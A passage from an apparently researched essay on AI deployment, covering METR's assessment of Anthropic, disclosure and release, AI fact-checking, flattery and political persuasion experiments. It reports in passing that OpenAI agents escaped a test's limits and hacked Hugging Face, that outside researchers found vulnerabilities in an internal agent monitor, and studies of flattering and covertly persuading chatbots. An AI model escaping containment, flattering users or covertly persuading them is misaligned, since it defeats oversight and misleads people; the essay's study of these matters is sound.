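Public release only partly closes this gap. A public model's safeguards can block safety research, because a researcher testing how the model misbehaves may send it the same requests as somebody trying to misuse it. Vetted researchers with a less restricted version could therefore learn things that ordinary users cannot. But somebody has to choose these researchers, as with newspapers, and the company could withdraw their access later.

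The timing of release also matters, because by the time the public got a Mythos-class model, any fault in it could already have affected work on its successors. Stix and colleagues want companies to tell selected staff and government agencies about a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures before using it internally. This would inform far fewer people than public release, but much earlier. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests the more drastic step of releasing them publicly before using them for that research.

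### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can also invite assessors in and let them report publicly. The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic. The assessment took about half a year's work for one person, far less scrutiny than Kokotajlo had in mind.

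METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

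The public could not have learned this by using Claude. METR could also compare Anthropic's published account with its private one. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Markus Brinsa reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

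Readers must take much of this on trust. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion. Mowshowitz adds that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

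Redaction does not always do this much damage. METR (2025) judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, justified on balance. An assessor can also find a report weak without making the hidden evidence public. For example, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey.

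Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on November 27. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but said the missing information could accelerate other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. His request is a sensible test of Anthropic's reason, because a committee could read the evidence without rivals seeing it, provided nobody leaked it.

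Assessors can also look for faults in systems that users never see. According to METR's *Updates*, in October one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and they found new vulnerabilities.

All of this depends on the companies' consent, whereas a critic needs only an account to test a publicly released model. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees. Yet *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that a month earlier the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

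### Whether releases have changed opinion or policy

Polling people before and after a major launch would provide weak evidence of its effect on public awareness. A launch comes with advertising and news coverage, so opinions could change because people read about the model rather than used it. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people already interested in AI are more likely to try it. It would be better to compare similar countries that got the same model at different times.

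The evidence on policy mostly shows that one event followed another, and several of those sequences in 2026 began without a public release. President Trump signed the June executive order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a week before the public could use a model of that class. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, responded by asking the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026) records that on November 30 an MP asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model.

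These cases weaken the claim that governments will stay unaware of a capability until the public has it, since they show that officials can pay attention to models the public has never used. Earlier releases may still have mattered. Public chatbots had been available for several years by 2026, and without experience of them, politicians and voters might have dismissed a company's warning about an unreleased model as marketing. The executive order might also have come anyway, so the sequence of events is weak evidence of what caused it.

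### Help for rivals

Releasing a model to inform people also gives rivals access to it. They can use it for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs, a method called distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, because it speeds up AI development generally and shrinks the leading company's lead. A smaller lead may spread power, but it also gives a cautious leader less time to slow down. The essay tentatively concludes that the benefits still outweigh this downside.

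Kokotajlo replies that well-resourced rivals find out anyway. He argues that the Chinese government will learn most of what a company would publish about its capabilities through spying and hacking, and that a safety case does little to help anyone build AI faster. This argument supports disclosure better than it supports release, because a spy who learns that a model exists, or how it scores, still can't use it or collect a large supply of its outputs. Smaller companies, which cannot run spying operations, would also gain more from a release than his reply suggests.

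Detailed disclosure can also help rivals. If White is right about the redacted material, the facts that would best inform the public about accelerating research are also among the most useful to competitors. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the material, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in withholding it whether or not the claim is true.

Developers can limit how much a release helps their rivals by adding safeguards that block frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, though these may also hinder outside safety researchers who use similar methods. How much a rival gains depends on how far behind it is. OpenAI was about three months behind Mythos Preview on one benchmark, so a public release of that model in April would have given OpenAI a better research tool for at most about three months, and for less time if its staff were already using GPT-5.6 Sol. A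 developer much further behind would have benefited for longer.

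## Whether AI use makes people's beliefs more accurate

People ask public AI models about elections, wars, medicine and whether a post on social media is true. Supporters of broad deployment expect this to leave society better informed. But a society can improve on one measure of this and get worse on another, so it helps to separate three:

- **Individual accuracy** is how often a person's beliefs are true.
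- **Diversity of views** is how much people differ in what they believe and how they came to believe it, so that they don't all make the same mistake.
- **Discernment** is how well people can tell trustworthy sources from others, including when an AI is wrong.

### How accuracy can rise while diversity falls

Suppose 105 people vote on whether a bridge is safe. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right about 98% of the time, because more than half of the voters are rarely wrong at once. Now suppose everyone asks the same AI, which is right 80% of the time, and believes its answer. Each person is more accurate than before, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, because all 105 people are wrong whenever the AI is.

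The example makes the world without AI look too good, since people there read the same newspapers and share many mistakes. Still, *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) found a similar pattern in real answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o was better than individual people at recognising emotions, but pooled answers from people were more accurate than pooled answers from GPT-4o. On one test, the pooled human answers were 99.8% accurate and GPT-4o's were 95.9% accurate. On a second test the figures were 96.0% and 92.4%, and pooling more of GPT-4o's answers did not improve accuracy.

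If people's views become less diverse because each person has looked at good evidence, that is a success. The danger is that people will agree because they all rely on the same source, which nobody has checked.

### Forethought's account of what could happen

In 2026 Forethought sorted the possible effects of AI on epistemics into the good, the bad and the ugly.

AI could make people's beliefs more accurate because it has wide knowledge and can do a lot of reasoning with little human effort. It could flag misleading claims wherever they appear online, show how reliable a speaker has been, produce forecasts as good as the best human forecasters', and make specialist knowledge available to other people. If enough of these uses work, finding out the truth could become easier than lying.

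AI's bad effects on the accuracy of people's beliefs are accidental. Technology may change the world faster than people can follow. Plausible errors and realistic fake pictures become easy to make, and people may rely on mediocre tools, end up in separate information bubbles or get out of practice at thinking for themselves.

Governments and companies could deliberately make people's beliefs less accurate by using AI for propaganda, for surveillance that punishes unwelcome opinions, or to bury important facts under large amounts of readable but distracting material. Forethought expects access to the best AI and to computing power to be unequal, and thinks this makes abuse more likely.

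Forethought also claims that early conditions reinforce themselves, because people with good tools can more easily recognise what would further improve their reasoning, while people with bad tools may not notice what is wrong. It therefore thinks it fairly likely that epistemics will become much better or much worse than they have ever been. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a list of plausible mechanisms, so this section first looks at what happens when people actually consult AI.

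### Chatbots compared with web search

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines, which many people would otherwise use. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their choice.

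Researchers randomly assigned 1,147 people to use either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, researched two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, and search engine users in about 20. In follow-up trials with another 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to flatter users or to argue for one side made no detectable difference.

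The phrase "as effectively" in the title is slightly stronger than the data allow. The estimated effect of researching a topic was 0.26 in the statistical model, and the extra effect of using a chatbot was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that range in both directions. Chatbots might therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The study is still evidence against the fear that chatbots leave voters misinformed, at least when people set out to research a topic.

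It also suggests that AI would save a couple of minutes for people who would have searched the web anyway. People who would not have checked at all could gain much more, but only if having a chatbot makes them check.

### Why dialogues with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs

Chatbots have done better at talking people out of conspiracy theories, which humans find hard to do. Costello, Pennycook and Rand investigated why in *Just the Facts* (2026). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then responded to their reasons for believing it, and they rated their confidence again. The researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time, with 1,290 people in the first experiment and 903 in the second.

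| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
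| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a dialogue | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. A large effect did not require a polite tone, apparent neutrality or a long exchange, although the first experiment could have missed differences of less than about six points. In the second experiment, 23% of the believers who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard dialogue, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated conversation.

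This is an encouraging sign about people's discernment, because it suggests that they respond to reasons and do not merely defer to a machine. Those who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less. AI's advantage here is probably its breadth of knowledge, since no human debunker knows the evidence against every theory a stranger might bring up. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and they gave their second rating right after the conversation.

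Some effects of talking to AI fade. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot posing as a Democrat or a Republican. When the chatbot gave an opinion they didn't expect from its party, participants afterwards saw the two parties as less far apart. Most of the study's effects had disappeared in a follow-up at least a month later.

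### Asking Grok whether a post is true

The social network X offers some evidence of how people use AI when nobody has asked them to, which experiments can't show. Its users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and get a public answer within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

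On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the work with 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time and they agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Many of these posts must have been hard to classify. Even so, when both bots rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6% of the time, and presumably at least one of them was wrong.

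Renault and colleagues also tested AI fact-checks in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But when participants knew the answer came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. People who ask Grok are more often Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats. Trust in an AI may therefore come to depend on politics, as trust in newspapers does.

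Wack and Warren looked at 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. This figure relies on Grok's own verdicts, though Perplexity agreed with about four in five of a sample. If the verdicts are roughly right, people who doubt a post are mistaken about half the time.

Older ways of correcting errors do little to reassure people that true claims are true. X's Community Notes lets volunteers attach corrections to posts, but its rules prevent it from displaying a note that confirms a post is accurate. It displayed a note on 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about, and *Asking Grok* (2026) likewise found little overlap between Community Notes and Grok. Reassuring somebody that a true claim is true improves their beliefs as much as correcting a false one, and AI does this on a scale that volunteers and professionals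 have not attempted.

Grok does less to help people tell true claims from false ones. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of its answers named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. A reader can therefore get a right answer without a way to tell it from a wrong one.

### What happens when the AI isn't there

People who watch an AI judge claims might learn to do it themselves, or they might stop practising. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. With a chatbot's help, their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

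This study suggests that accuracy and discernment can move in opposite directions, but the evidence is weak. No comparison group did the task without AI, so tiredness or harder items might explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had removed the items their system got wrong, so the 21-point gain came from using an AI that was unusually reliable on the material. The study provides stronger evidence that people failed to learn than that AI damaged their existing skills.

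The chatbot's design may matter. Participants did better on their own afterwards if their chatbot had tended to ask guiding questions, and worse if it had given the answer at the start. These are correlations from a small sample, but they suggest a trade-off between helping people quickly, which usually means giving them the answer, and helping them do well on their own.

### Errors in news answers

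Breaking news is hard for AI because reliable reports are scarce at first. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined how Grok performed in the first days of the Israel-Iran war, when users relied on it to make sense of events. One AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, posted as real, drew more than 6.8 million views on X.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found chatbots repeating false claims about AI-generated images and wars. After Full Fact published articles on the claims, Grok and a Gemini model got some of the answers right and cited those articles. OpenAI objected that the charity had tested its models through the developer interface instead of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts when it could have supplied the images.

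Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Rating claims this way is harder than telling true from false, and many of the models are probably out of date. But the title's claim that curated evidence can help fits with Full Fact's experience. Good answers depend partly on the work of reporters, and if chatbots take readers away from them, the answers could get worse even as the models improve.

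### Flattery

A chatbot can also mislead users by agreeing too readily. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering chatbots endorsed users' views and actions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations. Users became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also preferred the flattering chatbots and trusted them more.

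This seems to conflict with the British trials, in which telling GPT-4o to flatter users made no detectable difference. The subject matter may explain the conflict, since users can look up crime figures, but a chatbot asked who was to blame for an argument has only the user's account.

### Whether people end up thinking and writing alike

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an AI. Extensive AI use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use the AI heavily, so people with weaker opinions may have had it do more of the work.

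Their second study avoids that problem. It used 86 essays that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with those of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction. The models also altered the meaning, even when asked only to correct grammar. This is good evidence that AI editing makes texts more alike, but it doesn't show whether the writers would come to believe what the edited text says.

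Similar wording doesn't always mean similar ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code submitted to Kaggle, a data-science contest site, from 2019 to mid-2026. The code became more alike in wording, but Burtch found no sign that programmers' approaches had converged. Contests may be a special case because they reward finding what others have missed. Science rewards novelty too, yet Abdulhai and colleagues cite a finding that AI increases individual scientists' output while shrinking the range of topics scientists study.

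Some convergence of opinion might be welcome. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that an AI instructed to be neutral pulled groups away from extreme opinions. This would help a group that had talked itself into a foolish view, but the middle position isn't always correct.

### Do early conditions reinforce themselves?

Forethought supports its claim about feedback with historical examples. The Scientific Revolution gave people better methods, which helped them find still better ones, while cults cut their members off from anyone who might raise doubts. The examples show that such feedback loops exist, but they leave out the errors that people noticed and fixed.

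Forethought also describes feedback loops specific to AI. Models train partly on text that earlier models wrote, so mistakes can pass from one generation to the next. Early products also shape what users expect and will pay for. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that a tool that wins people's trust early might keep it by recommending itself over better tools.

A loop of this kind can level off. Suppose each improvement in people's reasoning leads to another half as large. An initial gain of 10 points then becomes 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, for a total that approaches 20. Improvement continues without limit only if later gains don't shrink in this way. The claim that society will end up in a very good or very bad state therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, which nobody has measured.

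The evidence is mixed. Research on flattery supports the commercial loop, because training a chatbot to please users may make it both less truthful and more popular. But Costello and colleagues found that evidence reduced belief in conspiracy theories, a standard example of beliefs that resist correction, even among people who said that most of their friends and family shared their views.

Forethought accepts that self-correcting forces also exist. People lose trust in bad sources and invent new ways of checking, and distorting the truth used to require many willing helpers. It worries that AI will replace those helpers and change the information people see too quickly for institutions to adapt. That could happen, but AI also speeds up checking, as Grok's replies on X show.

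### Where answers are hard to check

A comment on an essay by Ben, a writer on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. AI learns less from each example than people do and makes up for it with enormous amounts of data and feedback. This works for games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but much less well for philosophy or long-term strategy. Much of social science has the same difficulty. AI might therefore advance technology faster than it improves people's judgement about how to use it.

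The mathematical successes of 2026 don't resolve this objection, because no computer can check whether a government was right to delay a model the way it can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forethought largely accepts the point and warns that if developers train AI on the answers people find satisfying, they could get an AI that is persuasive on conceptual questions without being right, and nobody would be able to tell.

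There are two partial replies. First, forecasts can be scored, at least over months or a few years, so developers can train AI on some questions about politics and strategy. Second, according to another comment, on Forethought's own article, most of the work of finding things out collectively is closer to clerical work: tracing a claim to its origin, checking whether a cited study supports it, and collecting the arguments on each side. AI can probably help with these tasks long before it is good at philosophy.

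But the favourable experiments described here all concern factual claims. None of them shows that AI improves people's judgement about strategy or ethics, and decisions about advanced AI depend heavily on both.

### What wide deployment adds

The public already has chatbots, so releasing a new model adds only its improvements over the old ones, but these can be significant. Renault and colleagues found that the versions of Grok available to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

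Suppose a ministry reports that a flood barrier is adequate. If only officials and the construction company have a good AI fact-checker, they may make fewer honest mistakes, which matters because they make the decisions. But they can also use it to find weaknesses that outsiders are likely to miss. If everyone has one, a resident or local reporter can trace the figures, so the ministry has a reason to get them right before publishing. Only a few people need to check, since anyone who finds an error can tell the rest.

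Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) makes a similar argument about power. If AI greatly improves reasoning, it may be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so that they can check each other. The essay also gives a reason to care especially about what the people in charge believe. Its author thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes, and would cut their estimate of that risk by more than half if they knew people would have well-calibrated beliefs about it. Limited access could provide part of this benefit by informing the officials and developers who make the decisions, but it would do less to reveal whether they were being honest about what they had learned.

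Against these benefits stands the problem of shared error. In the vote on the bridge, it takes surprisingly few people to create it.

| People who follow the same AI | People who judge independently | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 98% |
| 10 | 95 | 96% |
| 21 | 84 | 86% |
| 35 | 70 | 80% |
| 105 | 0 | 80% |

Once a third of the voters follow the AI, the group is no more accurate than the AI alone. In a group of 105, for example, 35 voters follow the AI. When it is wrong, at least 53 of the other 70 would have to vote for the right answer to outvote them, which almost never happens.

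Having several models helps if they make different mistakes. If the 105 people split evenly among five AIs, each right 80% of the time independently of the others, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Real models are only partly independent. Grok and Perplexity often disagree, but in Abdulhai and colleagues' study, all three companies' models pushed essays in the same direction.

The developer of a dominant hosted model can correct a mistake for everybody at once, but could introduce a bias just as quickly. Open weights make it easier for people to run different versions. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of writing, that a shared AI can draw everyone towards one norm, while personalised AIs need not. But personalised AIs could produce the separate bubbles that Forethought fears.

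The voting example assumes that people believe whatever the AI tells them. People who check its evidence will sometimes catch its mistakes, which makes their votes partly independent again. Being able to see a model's sources matters more as more people rely on it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call for AI whose claims people can test and trace to their origins. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes software that would show where a claim came from and how robust it is.

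## How persuasive AI is and who gains from it

AI can talk people both into and out of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. Participants reported more trust in AI after hearing the case for the theory than after hearing the case against it.

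Two distinctions help in judging whether such results mean that broad deployment will bring mass persuasion. Honest persuasion differs from manipulation, and how persuasive a conversation is differs from how likely it is to take place.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them to bypass that scrutiny. The boundary is hard to draw. A chatbot can mislead people using only true statements, by leaving out contrary facts or by making claims faster than anyone could check them. One rough test is whether the listener would still have changed their mind if they had known what the chatbot left out and who had instructed it. Honest persuasion can also cause problems, for example when one side can afford far more of it than the other.

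The effect of AI conversations on a whole country depends on three quantities:

change in public opinion = share of people who have the conversation × average change among them × share of the change that lasts

Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have a conversation with an AI that raises their support for a policy by 10 points, and 40% of the change remains a month later. National support would then be 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points higher after that month. If half of all voters had the conversation, it would be 2 points higher. Experiments have measured fairly well how much a conversation changes people's views and how much of the change lasts, but most of them pay people to talk to the AI, so they can't measure what share of voters a campaign could get to have the conversation.

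### How much one conversation changes opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported the largest of these experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* that December. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points more than in a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

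Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring messages to them.

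A companion study in *Nature*, led by Hause Lin, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in real elections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the American sample as 2,306 and notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because few Americans were still forming an opinion of Trump.

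Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect remained after a month. They contrast the results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the chatbot effect was measured on a scale of support for a candidate, not in vote choices. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris still votes for Trump, so a shift of 3.9 points on the scale would change the vote by less than 3.9 percentage points unless many voters were near the middle.

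A direct comparison with advertising avoids this problem. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, some participants talked to one of four models about whether immigrants living in the country illegally should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, while others watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The conversations raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 points for the conversations and 5.9 for the video, but the video figure came from an earlier study because the video had failed to display.

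The AI had more of each person's attention, since a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. A video might still change more minds per minute, and a campaign can show it to people who would never agree to talk to a chatbot.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In June 2026, a team from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released a study comparing how persuasive AI and skilled people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

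| Human persuaders | Their average effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

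In a further test, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without these limits, the AI's replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. The test limited speed and length together, so it is unclear which matters more.

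The advantage would therefore probably be smaller in speech. The debaters, who couldn't paste text, typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. A canvasser can say far more in the same time than they could type, and an AI can't speak much faster than a person and still be understood. The AI might keep some advantage from knowing more facts, but nobody tested that in these experiments.

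The effects also faded. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Many claims, some of them false

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, while telling it only to be as persuasive as it could shifted them by 8.3. Techniques from political psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The contest with debaters fits this pattern, because the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed down.

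But more facts don't always make AI more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues used the same instructions, they found no overall gain, and GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Most of the claims the models made in the *Science* experiments were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. With the most persuasive configurations, the average was 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Participants in those conversations therefore received about 16 accurate claims instead of about five, and between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

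False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't detectably more persuasive. According to Waldron, David Rand, a senior author of the *Science* and *Nature* studies, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

If Rand is right, requiring models to be accurate should greatly hinder people with a false case and hinder honest campaigners only a little. The conspiracy experiments support this, since telling the models to provide only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for conspiracy theories. Listeners can't be expected to enforce such a rule themselves, because in the contest with debaters, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

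### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's rating of a policy doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change behavior, with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

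The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one.

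In the same study, AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with a petition, but mostly got signatures from people who already agreed. A campaign might therefore gain more from using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents.

AI can also persuade people to donate money. In the contest with professional canvassers, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

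### Whether the conversation happens

In all these experiments, the researchers set up a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features of a commercial product, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group used the ordinary chatbot. A second used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

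Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert argument by 1 point, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The main difficulty was finding conversations in which the chatbot could bring up basic income. The researchers had picked the topic because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

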